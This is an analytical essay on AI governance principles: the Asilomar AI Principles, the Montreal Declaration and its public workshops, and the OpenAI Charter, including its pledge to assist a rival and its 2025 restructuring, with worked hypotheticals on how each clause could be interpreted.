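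O'Keefe and colleagues deal only with who should profit from advanced AI and leave open who should control it. Under Clause 17, the power people gain by controlling highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the social and civic processes that keep a society healthy.

In one hypothetical case, a political party uses AI in a lawful election campaign. Its system holds a private conversation with each of ten million voters, makes only true statements and tells people that it is a machine. The party stays within the spending limit and wins. It respected the civic process if that means only the vote, since everyone voted freely and officials counted correctly. But it largely bypassed the process if that includes public argument, in which opponents hear a claim and can answer it. The party could also claim to have improved the process, because voters ended up better informed.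 Hibbard worried about this kind of influence. He expected people to adopt talking machines as constant companions, which could then manipulate their opinions and create extreme pressure to conform.

In the second case, an elected government passes a law replacing its tax inspectors, benefits officers and police commanders with AI. Decisions come faster and bribery stops. But human officials can refuse an unlawful order, warn a newspaper or resign. Replacing them weakens this check on the people in charge, who now need fewer people's consent to carry out their orders. Clause 16 doesn't prevent this, because humans chose to delegate these decisions. A better safeguard would be to build the system to refuse unlawful orders and put it under independent control, but clause 17 doesn't require this.

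The third case is a company whose systems run a country's hospitals, tax collection and air defence. The company has broken no law and made no threats, but ministers still drop a bill it dislikes because they cannot risk losing its services. If subversion requires a deliberate act, the company has complied with clause 17. If dependence itself counts, the company breached the clause by selling systems good enough for the government to depend on, and the government contributed by buying them. The wording slightly favours the second reading, since it refers to the power that control confers rather than to how that power is used. A company could respect the clause by making its systems easy to replace, though it would have a strong commercial reason not to.

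Clause 17 also rests on the assumption that present civic processes deserve protection. That is reasonable where elections are fair and courts are independent, but under a dictatorship it could protect the wrong people. If dissidents used advanced AI to evade state censorship, the censors could accuse them of subverting a social process on which order depended. The dissidents would answer that censorship makes a society unhealthy and that they were improving it. Hibbard's objection applies here, since people disagree about what a healthy society is and the clause gives no way to settle the disagreement. The clause also doesn't cover an AI system that has escaped everyone's control, because it binds only the people who have control.

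### Human values and widely shared ideals

Clauses 10 and 11 are meant to keep AI systems in line with human values. Clause 10 covers only "highly autonomous" systems. It requires designers to make it possible to assure that a system's goals and behaviour will match human values throughout its operation. A system that has behaved perfectly for five years would still fall short if nobody could show that it would continue to do so.

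Bartosch and colleagues doubted that anyone could produce this kind of evidence. They discussed the clause on explaining failures and cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a system whose behaviour people could not reconstruct from its algorithms. They also asked what would happen if a system had to satisfy so many conflicting values that only another AI could weigh them.

Clause 11 covers every AI system and applies to operators as well as designers. Its list is more specific than "human values": dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. But these can conflict. If an employment service used AI in a region where custom keeps women out of certain trades, recommending those trades to women would uphold their rights but disregard the local culture, and not recommending them would do the reverse. Most human-rights lawyers would put the women's rights first, but clause 11 has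 no order of priority. Hibbard made the general point that people have conflicting interests and disagree about abstract values, and that the drafters had not explained how to balance them.

Under clause 23, developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The word "only" makes this stricter than the clauses on benefit and prosperity. A government that built a superintelligence to dominate its rivals would clearly violate this clause. A company that built one to sell to everybody is a harder case, because it would be serving its shareholders and would claim to be serving humanity too.

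The clause does not specify which ideals are widely shared. Bartosch and colleagues noted that being rich, having fun and following religious rules to the letter are widespread ideals in parts of the world. They estimated that a woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have more than a billion supporters. Many people even reject parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

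One response is to count only ideals that almost nobody opposes, such as relieving hunger. These would give a superintelligence little guidance on most important decisions, because even people who agree that hunger is bad disagree about property, migration and the treatment of animals. Another response is to follow the majority, which would let the most populous countries outvote the rest on religion and family life. A third is to leave disputed questions to each country. On abortion, that would mean helping to enforce each country's existing law, and people on the losing side would not regard this as neutral.

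The third response is probably the least bad, because people could still change the law later. But it is a political choice, and the clause leaves open both what to choose and who decides. Bartosch and colleagues would first have asked why humanity should allow a superintelligence at all. The clause restricts the purposes for which one may be built, which presupposes that some are acceptable.

### Racing, weapons and self-improvement

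Clause 5, "Race Avoidance", is unusual in naming the people who must act: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Despite its title, the clause doesn't forbid racing, so two companies could compete at full speed and still comply if they cooperated on safety. A company that refused to talk to its rivals would breach the clause even if its own safety practices were excellent.

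The main weakness of clause 5 is that a team can cut corners on safety only if a standard exists. Bartosch and colleagues pointed out that AI had no such standards in 2018, and they expected legislation to lag behind the technology. If one laboratory tests a system for six months and another for six weeks, the clause gives no basis for saying that the second has cut a corner. Bartosch and colleagues also thought that trust and openness were realistic mainly between individuals. When company profits or national security conflict with cooperation, a researcher who follows the clause may lose a job or even go to prison. Companies that cooperate may also attract the attention of competition authorities, a risk that O'Keefe and colleagues mention for joint corporate commitments in general.

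Clause 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Such weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. A race takes at least two participants, so a single state could build thousands of these weapons without breaching the clause if no other state responded. If others did respond, each could blame the rest. Bartosch and colleagues complained that the clause doesn't outlaw the weapons themselves or cover attacks below the level of armed force, such as sabotaging vehicles or undermining democracies. They acknowledged that FLI had gone further elsewhere by showing a deliberately shocking film about the weapons' dangers at UN talks in November 2017. Hibbard supported clause 18 but wanted similar concern about AI races in politics and business.

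Clause 22, on systems that improve or copy themselves, has stronger wording. It is one of only three clauses, with 13 and 21, that use "must"; most of the list uses "should". Bartosch and colleagues disliked the vague "efforts" in clause 21 but thought the wording of clause 22 suited its subject. They objected that clause 22 still permits such systems and does not mention the option of a ban, although they admitted that someone might ignore a ban to gain power.

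Clause 22 applies to systems "designed to" improve themselves, which leaves its scope open to dispute. A company might train a general programming assistant and then use it to write most of the code for the next version, which writes still more of the code for the one after. The cycle could speed up considerably, yet the company could say that it had only designed a programming tool. The clause would be harder to avoid if its test were based on what a system does rather than on what its makers intended.

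Clause 22 also doesn't define "strict." It has no equivalent of the biologists' four levels of containment, so each developer can decide which measures are strict enough for its own system. The omission is understandable, since nobody in 2017 had built a system of this kind and the drafters would have had to guess what could contain it.

### Criticisms of the wording

Hibbard thought that openness would partly make up for this vagueness. Clauses 7 and 8 require explanations only after an AI system causes harm or takes part in a court's decision, and he considered this requirement much too narrow. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably, and he saw little reason in history for such trust. Hibbard, who had been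 invited to the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting but not to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles because they did not require this disclosure.

Hibbard considered the objection that publishing methods would help malicious developers. He replied that data matters more than algorithms, and quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, as saying that better algorithms put a competitor only a year or so ahead. A year may be a long time in a race, so this reply is weaker than he supposed, but his underlying argument still holds. Disclosure would let outsiders see which meaning of "shared broadly" a company had chosen, though it wouldn't determine what the phrase means. A company could also disclose a system's purpose without publishing its code.

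Bartosch and colleagues made a more legal complaint, that numerous terms were undefined, such as "appropriate" planning and "widespread" ideals (in the official text, "commensurate" care and "widely shared" ideals), and asked who had the right to define them. They also objected to the voting rule. At Asilomar a restriction needed 90% support to get on the list, whereas under the EU's precautionary principle, as they understood it, developers would have needed 90% support to go ahead. They still called the principles an excellent starting point for discussion, but objected to using them to set absolute limits.

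Blue and Hogan made some of the same points six years later and referred readers to the German paper for more. Both groups of critics note that intelligence can be undirected and still beneficial, which makes the contrast in clause 1 weak. They also note that the privacy right in clause 12 covers data people generate but not data that others collect about them. Blue and Hogan add a criticism of clause 3, which calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. They point out that conflict is also a normal part of making policy, and doubt that policy-makers should be expected to go along with industry.

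The best reply to all these critics is that the principles needed general wording to win agreement under the 90% rule. People can also agree on a general aim first and work out exact terms later, as the windfall clause shows. FLI's money supported the work on that clause. FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* also invited readers to disagree with the principles, provided they did so politely.

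This reply works well for clauses 15 and 23, where any exact version would have taken sides. It works less well for clause 12, where mentioning data collected about people would have made the right clearer without requiring agreement on any large question of value. It also doesn't explain why nobody was given the job of interpreting the text. California's legislators could have taken it on, but the resolution they considered in 2023 copies all 23 clauses without defining any of their terms (AGORA, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023). In practice, the companies building the systems were left to interpret the clauses, and they have the most to gain from a lenient reading.

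## The Montreal Declaration and its public deliberation

Ten months after attending the Asilomar conference, Yoshua Bengio was helping to draft another set of principles, this one through public deliberation. On 2 and 3 November 2017 the Université de Montréal and the province's research-funding body, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, held a forum on the socially responsible development of AI. A committee of nine presented a preliminary text at the end of the forum, and the university then invited the public to work on it for most of a year. The final version, the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), came out on 4 December 2018. A much longer report of the same title includes a chapter on the method by Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), a philosopher and a design scholar who co-directed the project.

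### From seven values to ten principles

The preliminary text listed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, the committee kept it simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete it. The Asilomar organisers also ended up with wording that almost everyone could accept, but in their final text rather than a draft.

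Between February and October 2018, more than 500 people took part in 15 workshops. Some were three-hour meetings in public libraries, and others were day-long events in Montreal, Quebec City and Paris that mixed citizens with experts and representatives of interest groups. At a typical library meeting, people heard an introduction to AI and its ethics, then discussed short stories set in Quebec in 2025 in groups of six to ten. In one story, an insurer asks a customer to change his lifestyle because of his personal data. In another, a judge grants probation against an algorithm's advice. Each group named the ethical problems in its story, proposed measures that Quebec could take between 2018 and 2020, and wrote the front page of a 2020 newspaper reporting one of them.

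One table of eight people discussed a city with fenced-off lanes where self-driving cars could travel at 50 km/h. Cyclists and pedestrians had begun to disrupt the lanes, knowing the cars would protect them. The group raised the usual question of who is liable for a crash but did not make it a priority. It was more concerned that someone could hack a centralised system, that rich districts would get the smoothest roads, and that travel would lose its spontaneity. The group's front page announced a course in public libraries on living with self-driving vehicles.

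Voarino and colleagues (2018) analysed the winter sessions for the same report and counted 190 proposals from 45 tables. The main proposals were legal rules, training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI. The researchers concluded that participants wanted the state to take the lead. One table suggested nationalising AI and making programmers public servants.

The workshops clearly changed the list of principles, though the drafters did not adopt everything in the form that participants had asked for.

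| What participants asked for | What the final text has |
|---|---|
| Separate principles for diversity and equity, in place of "justice" | Principles 6 and 7 |
| A principle of caution | Principle 8 |
| A principle of environmental sustainability | Principle 10 |
| A principle that people can understand and challenge an algorithm's decision | Clauses 5.1 and 5.2, within the principle on democracy |
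| A principle recognising that people can change (one workshop) | No principle; clause 7.4 opposes locking people into a profile |
| A right to be judged by a human | Clause 9.2: a human takes the final decision "where time and circumstance permit" |
| A right to be forgotten | Clause 3.6: "extensive control" over personal data, with no mention of erasing it |

Experts controlled the beginning and end of the process. They chose the seven values, wrote the stories, briefed the participants, sorted the results into categories and drafted the final clauses. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledged that the declaration was not simply a record of what people had said in the workshops, and that there was no formula for selecting principles. All nine people who wrote the preliminary text were among the 18 credited with the final one. Participants had more influence over the declaration's subjects than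 over its wording. They could propose an addition when a problem matched none of the seven values, but unlike the Asilomar guests, they had no vote on the finished clauses.

### Who took part and who held the pen

Dilhac and Abrassart made diversity the first condition of a good deliberation, and wanted groups to be as mixed as possible in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. Slightly more women than men took part. The participants were much less mixed in education. Of the 218 people whose qualifications appear in the report, at least 184 (84%) had a university degree and 39 had a doctorate. Only five had no education beyond high school. (These figures cover fewer than half of the 500 participants, so the rest may have been different.)

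Their jobs were also unevenly spread, with 63 people in information technology and 46 in research, but only seven mentions of retail, hospitality, transport and warehousing combined. This matters because one of the stories was about a logistics company that might cut a third of its jobs by automating parcel sorting and trucks. The report presents one table's discussion at length, and that table consisted of nearly ten researchers and experts and one citizen who had already attended a library session. A warehouse worker might have had a different view of what "socially responsible restructuring" should mean.

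The organisers recruited through universities, research centres, partners' websites and the libraries, so they mostly reached people who already followed the subject. They also sought out people who didn't. At the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in the Saint-Michel district of Montreal, high-school students and retirees discussed a story about a smart refrigerator and talked about cooking as an expression of affection, which no other group had raised in response to the same story. This supports the organisers' belief that laypeople notice things that experts miss, but it also suggests that the other sessions missed something because of who attended them.

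There was also a mathematical argument for holding many small meetings. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, showed that a group's majority is more likely to be right than any one member if each member is right more often than not and judges independently. If nine people each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 73% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 27%. Dilhac and Abrassart conceded that people who talk to each other aren't independent, but argued that well-run discussion makes each of them more competent and that repeating the sessions makes up for the small size of the groups.

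This is less reassuring than it sounds, because participants at different tables drew on similar briefings and the same set of stories. A slant in that material could have pushed many tables in the same direction, and repeating the sessions would not have corrected it. Condorcet's result also assumes that the question has a right answer, and there may not be one for how much privacy to give up for public safety.

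The drafters' independence is also open to question. Four of the original nine had a professional stake in the success of AI in Montreal. Bengio was scientific director of Mila, the city's AI research institute, and of IVADO, a data-science institute where two other drafters worked. Joëlle Pineau directed Facebook's AI laboratory in the city. The larger final team included specialists in law, public health and ethics, among them the president of Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology, so industry was far from the only influence on the text. But Voarino and colleagues ended their analysis with the hope that its findings would "help overcome skepticism of AI development", an odd aim for a consultation that had invited people to voice their doubts.

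*On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls the process a "keystone" for including people from every level of society. Bengio wrote the paper with Alexandra Luccioni, so this praise comes from a participant.

During the process, members of the public and others asked the organisers who was writing the declaration, what it would change, and whether surrounding AI with ethical principles was a way of condoning it. Some doubted that public institutions had the ability or the will to regulate such lucrative technology. Dilhac and Abrassart accepted that each question had some merit. They responded to the charge of expert control by saying that experts were there to inform citizens and point out bad arguments, and had no intention of producing a framework for citizens simply to approve. They added that experts have biases of their own, such as too much faith in their predictions,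 and that making them argue with everyone else reduces these biases.

They answered the charge of condoning AI by saying that complaining about a technology neither prevents nor influences it, so critics would do better to join in. This reply dismisses the objection too quickly. Participants in the sessions on justice wanted a major public consultation, on the theme "For or against AI in law", before any court used AI. They considered rejecting it a real possibility, and a process that began from principles for developing AI responsibly left little room for that.

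Even so, the public had a much larger part in the Montreal Declaration than in the Asilomar Principles. Blue and Hogan's main complaint about Asilomar was that the public had no part in it. The Montreal participants were unrepresentative, but they added subjects to the text, including the environment, which the Asilomar list omits.

### Clauses that go beyond general benefit

Many of the declaration's clauses resemble Asilomar's. A few are considerably more demanding, and they deal with power as well as benefit.

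Under clause 6.2, the development of AI must help eliminate relationships of domination based on differences of "power, wealth, or knowledge". Suppose a company gives every school a free tutoring system and grades rise everywhere. After ten years the schools can no longer teach without it, and the company dictates the curriculum. The company would satisfy Asilomar's clause on shared benefit, since every school benefits. It would still breach clause 6.2, because the schools now depend on its goodwill.

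Clause 6.3 settles part of the earlier puzzle about shared prosperity. It requires AI to produce benefits for all "by reducing social inequalities and vulnerabilities". In the earlier example, the world's income doubles while the poorer half's rises only from 10 to 12, so the richer half goes from nine times the poorer half's income to almost 16 times. That outcome doesn't meet the requirement, although the clause doesn't specify how far the gap should narrow.

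Clause 7.6 requires the supply of AI systems in each category of service to be diverse enough to prevent de facto monopolies from forming and undermining individual freedoms. This requirement probably came from the workshops, where most participants wanted to prevent monopolies and one table complained of the "massive concentration of power" in the largest American technology companies. But a company can diversify its own market only by competing less hard, so in practice the duty falls on competition authorities, which the clause does not mention. The requirement also depends on how categories are defined, since a company might have many rivals in chatbots and none in systems that can run a power grid.

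Clause 9.3 reserves the decision to kill for human beings. Unlike Asilomar's clause against an arms race in autonomous weapons, it applies even to a single weapon that selects and kills a person by itself. Humans must "always" make this decision, whereas the neighbouring clause on other important decisions makes an exception for time and circumstance. None of the 18 stories discussed in the first half of 2018 was about war, though respondents to the project's online questionnaire named weapons second only to healthcare as a field where institutions should control AI.

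The clause is hard to apply when it is unclear what counts as deciding. An officer might order a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle that enters a valley in the next 12 hours, then go to sleep. The officer chose the target type, place and time, but no human decided to kill the particular crew that drove in at dawn. The officer's defenders could still call this a human decision, and the clause does not rule that out.

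Principle 1, the widest in scope, says that AI must permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings", meaning any being that can feel. A system that made chicken cheaper by packing the birds closer together would breach this principle if the birds suffered more, even though it would benefit millions of shoppers. The idea seems to have come from the experts, since Dilhac and Abrassart used it to explain how they turned the first seven values into principles. The principle would also cover an AI system that could feel, if one ever existed, a subject the Asilomar list leaves out.

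The declaration has a glossary, which answers one of the critics' complaints about the Asilomar text. It covers terms such as "chatbot" and "open data" but not "domination", "monopoly" or "sentient", the words most likely to cause an argument. It defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Under clause 9.5, it is unreasonable to blame a system's developers or users for harm if the system has proved reliable and was used as intended. Together, the definition and the clause would excuse the makers of a diagnostic program that was wrong 49% of the time. The drafters can't have meant this, and clause 8.3 separately demands strict testing before a product reaches the market, but nobody seems to have checked the glossary against clause 9.5.

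### A test case: releasing a powerful open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the system learned in training. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. Suppose a company wants to release one that is excellent at biology and might help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Clause 5.10 states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". The public seems to have agreed, since respondents to the online questionnaire overwhelmingly wanted the results of AI studies to be available. But clause 8.2 calls it prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence".

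The declaration includes rules for interpreting its principles. No principle ranks above another, although circumstances may give one more weight. Readers may interpret the principles in different ways, but their interpretations must be consistent so that the principles don't conflict. As a general rule, one principle's field of application sets the limits of another.

Under the consistency rule, clause 5.10, which is about research, could be read as covering only findings. The company could then satisfy both clauses by publishing its papers and withholding the weights. But there are good reasons to think that openness includes the weights. Other researchers can't properly check or build on a model they don't have, and clause 6.7 supports the development of "commons algorithms", which a community can share freely.

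In that case the rule about limits applies, and openness gives way to prudence if the two conditions in 8.2 are met. The model meets the first, because a pathogen endangers public health. The second requires a "high probability", but the clause doesn't say over what period. If a million people download the model and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it to cause an outbreak, the chance of at least one outbreak is about 10% in the first year and about 63% over ten years. Many people would not call 10% a high probability, but 63% is high. The longer period seems right for a release that nobody can reverse, but a company eager to publish could choose the shorter one.

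Clause 8.2 also accounts for how likely misuse is, but not for how bad it would be. A model that would probably cause many mild cases of food poisoning meets both conditions more easily than one with a small chance of causing a pandemic. Clause 5.5, on algorithms that public authorities use to make decisions, has a better test. It exempts from publication those that present "a high risk of serious danger if misused". Someone could cite the rule on coherence to apply this test to 8.2, but that would come close to rewriting the clause.

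A cautious developer could also argue that it may hold the weights back even if the probability is low. Clause 8.2 makes restriction prudent when both conditions hold but does not make it imprudent otherwise, and principle 8 sets a general duty to anticipate harm "as far as possible". Its rivals could answer with clauses 7.6 and 6.2, since a company that keeps its best model secret strengthens its own position and widens the gap in knowledge between it and everyone else. The Declaration does not rank its principles, so each side can claim that the circumstances favour the one it prefers.

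Under the reading rules, therefore, a harmless model should be open, and one that criminals would very probably use to kill people should not. The rules don't settle the cases in between, which are the ones developers argue about. The declaration is more useful on procedure. Clause 8.3 requires safety tests before release, for free systems as well as those for sale, and the tests must be open to the relevant public authorities. Clause 5.3 requires that the code always be accessible to those authorities. A company that followed both clauses would at least have to show its reasoning to the authorities before publishing the weights, though it would still make the final choice.

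### After publication

Individuals and organisations can sign the declaration on its official page, and the text is available in ten languages. Signing is easy because the declaration creates no body to monitor signatories and doesn't require them to report. The project has published a report on its activities from 2018 to 2022, but evidence that the declaration influenced developers would have to come from their conduct, for instance if a signatory withheld or redesigned a product because of a clause.

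Dilhac and Abrassart described the declaration as a road map that people would revise as the technology changed, and they wanted a lasting institution to continue the consultations. The official page, however, still lists the ten principles of 2018.

Quebec has since legislated on some of the same subjects. Its 2021 privacy reform, known as Law 25, requires companies to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated and, on request, to explain the main factors and parameters behind it. This resembles clauses 5.2 and 5.8 of the declaration, even in wording. The law also lets people demand, in some circumstances, that a company stop circulating personal information or remove links to it. This is part of the right to be forgotten, which workshop participants had wanted but the declaration left out. European data-protection law already had similar rules when the declaration appeared,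 however, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the declaration influenced Law 25. The Quebec rule on explanations is also narrower than the declaration, because it doesn't apply if a human takes any real part in the decision.

Canada's federal government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, with duties for the makers of "high-impact" systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session.

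## The OpenAI Charter and its later revisions

OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, published its Charter in April 2018, while the Montreal workshops were still going on. OpenAI described the Charter as a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The Charter doesn't name these people or mention a vote, so outsiders can't tell what they asked for or how much of it OpenAI accepted.

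### What the Charter promises

OpenAI's mission under the Charter is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is more precise than anything in the Asilomar text, but "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people at all office work but couldn't nurse a patient or wire a house might qualify as AGI under only some of these measures.

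Every duty in the Charter falls on OpenAI, whereas many Asilomar clauses leave open who is responsible. The company commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", wording that leaves OpenAI to decide how much concentration is too much.

OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, like the one a trustee owes to the children whose money she manages. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity".

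The Charter also commits OpenAI to "minimize" conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, points to a $20 billion contract with the chip-maker Cerebras, in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo held shares. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total. These figures are a reason for suspicion but don't prove a breach, since the commitment allows some conflicts and people with a stake can step aside from a decision.

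The Charter commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to promoting the adoption of that research across the field. OpenAI also promises to work with other institutions and to provide public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. It already expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication, so its later secrecy does not by itself violate the Charter.

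The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This fits awkwardly with its most unusual promise, to give up the lead in certain circumstances.

### The pledge to assist a rival

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

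If two companies are competing and one is six months ahead, the leader can spend at most six months on extra safety tests before the other catches up. If the other company stops competing and helps, the leader can take as long as it needs. The promise to stop and help only works if the leader believes it, since otherwise the leader will keep racing.

#### Who judges the trigger

The Charter suggests that a "typical" trigger "might" be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It names no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's chances itself, mostly from the models the competitor had chosen to release. The competitor would know more, but if it wanted OpenAI's help it would have a reason to exaggerate. The pledge would apply at a 55% chance but not at 45%, and no one has a track record of forecasting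 AGI that could separate the two.

The words "before we do" narrow the pledge further. If OpenAI put a rival's chance of success at 55% and its own at 60%, it could argue that the rival was not ahead and that the pledge didn't apply. Two equally matched companies could both make this promise in good faith and keep competing because each thought it was ahead.

With several close rivals, OpenAI could also keep competing even when one of them would probably build AGI within two years. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66% (1 minus 0.7 cubed), yet no single rival passes 50%. The race would be most dangerous with three or more companies this close together.

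#### Anthropic as a test case

In 2026, Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the rival project that OpenAI's Charter promises to assist if it comes close to building AGI first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to work at OpenAI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, put Anthropic's valuation that April at $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI's. If OpenAI's directors put Anthropic's chance of building AGI within two years at 55% and their own company's at 40%, this would meet the Charter's suggested trigger of a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

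The directors must then decide whether Anthropic is value-aligned. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War instead. Directors who admired the refusal would count it in Anthropic's favour, but any who thought elected governments should decide how to defend a country would count it against the company. The Charter doesn't specify whose values a project must share. If the standard is agreement with OpenAI, any serious policy dispute between the two companies could disqualify Anthropic.

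"Stop competing" could mean closing ChatGPT, or only ending work on more capable models. Assistance could vary just as widely. The least demanding form would be sharing safety research, which the Charter already commits OpenAI to do. OpenAI could also lend engineers and computing capacity, or hand over its models. Computing capacity might be the most useful of these, since OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

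But extra engineers and computers could also help Anthropic reach AGI sooner. Unless the agreement also slowed the work, it could defeat OpenAI's purpose, which was to gain time for precautions. Anthropic might also refuse the help. And competition authorities would probably want to examine an agreement between two of the largest AI companies to stop competing, even one made for safety.

### From a profit cap to a shareholding

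"Benefit" was a stated aim of OpenAI in 2018, and a year later it became part of the organization's finances. OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, Microsoft would receive a portion of future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment (The Conversation, 2026). The non-profit had a right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns.

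The October 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion.

If the first investors put in $1 billion and the company eventually paid its owners $400 billion, then under the cap the investors would receive $100 billion and the non-profit $300 billion. With a 26% shareholding, the Foundation would instead receive $104 billion and the other shareholders $296 billion.

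The Foundation does worse with shares only if total payouts exceed about $135 billion ($100 billion divided by 0.74), the point at which the two arrangements are equal. Under the cap, the non-profit gets none of the first $100 billion.

| Total paid to owners | Non-profit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
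| $400 billion | $300 billion | $104 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

This simplification leaves out later investors and employees, as well as the small ordinary stake, about 2% by 2023 reporting, that the non-profit held under the old structure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its later caps. But compared with any cap of this kind, the new structure leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if profits become enormous, which is the case the cap was meant for.

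OpenAI made the change because it needed capital. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional structure without caps. Two months after the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, so the claim that investors wanted different terms seems true. As "The Windfall Clause" had predicted for promises of this kind, the cap became unwelcome once huge profits were no longer a remote possibility.

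Not For Private Gain calls the Foundation's new stake a loss for the public unless it matches the expected value of what the non-profit gave up. A fair comparison would have to include the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The 2025 stake implied a company worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring that to roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. OpenAI describes the Foundation as potentially the largest single long-term beneficiary of its success, but this depends on the warrant because Microsoft holds 27%. The coalition worries that the warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, even though the Foundation is supposed to be able to slow the company down.

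How much "all of humanity" receives depends on what the Foundation spends. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the non-profit granted $7.6 million in 2024. It promised $25 billion in October 2025, with no time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year. The $1 billion is over a hundred times the 2024 figure but less than 1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, thinks it is equally important whether the product itself serves humanity, which can't be determined from the accounts.

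### The mission wording in tax filings

American charities describe their mission in a public annual tax form. OpenAI has filed nine of these forms and changed the wording of its mission six times, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*. In the forms for 2022 and 2023, its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which OpenAI filed in late 2025, removed "safely" and the clause about financial return, leaving the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

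Ebrahim, who drew attention to the change, takes it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that the phrasing has changed over time but the goal has not. This reply has some merit, because the new wording is the mission sentence from the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI can't have written to suit a restructuring seven years later. However, the Charter follows that sentence with commitments on safety, which the tax form omits.

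The removal of "unconstrained" is probably better evidence that OpenAI's priorities had changed. By then it had accepted money on the condition that it restructure for investors, so the old wording would have been hard to defend.

Ebrahim also argues that it is hard to hold directors legally accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. The tax form doesn't settle this, because OpenAI's legal mission is the one in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company under state law. The attorneys general of two states had just negotiated over how the new company would carry out that mission.

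### The agreement with the attorneys general

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the non-profit to run charitable projects in health, education and science while a separate company ran the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control. Critics had by then petitioned Bonta to intervene. In a letter to him that month, OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's arguments failed once the facts were fairly presented.

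California Attorney General Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced similar terms the next day. Any dispute under the California agreement goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. These terms bind OpenAI much more firmly than the Charter, which it could rewrite alone. But a judge could find a breach of some duties more easily than others.

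| Duty in the California agreement | What a judge could check |
|---|---|
| Publish the Charter | Whether it is on the website |
| Within a year, have a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board | The list of directors |
| Give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of the company's mission | The date of the notice; the duty doesn't include a veto for the state |
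| Report publicly each year on progress toward the mission | Whether a report exists, less easily whether it is honest |
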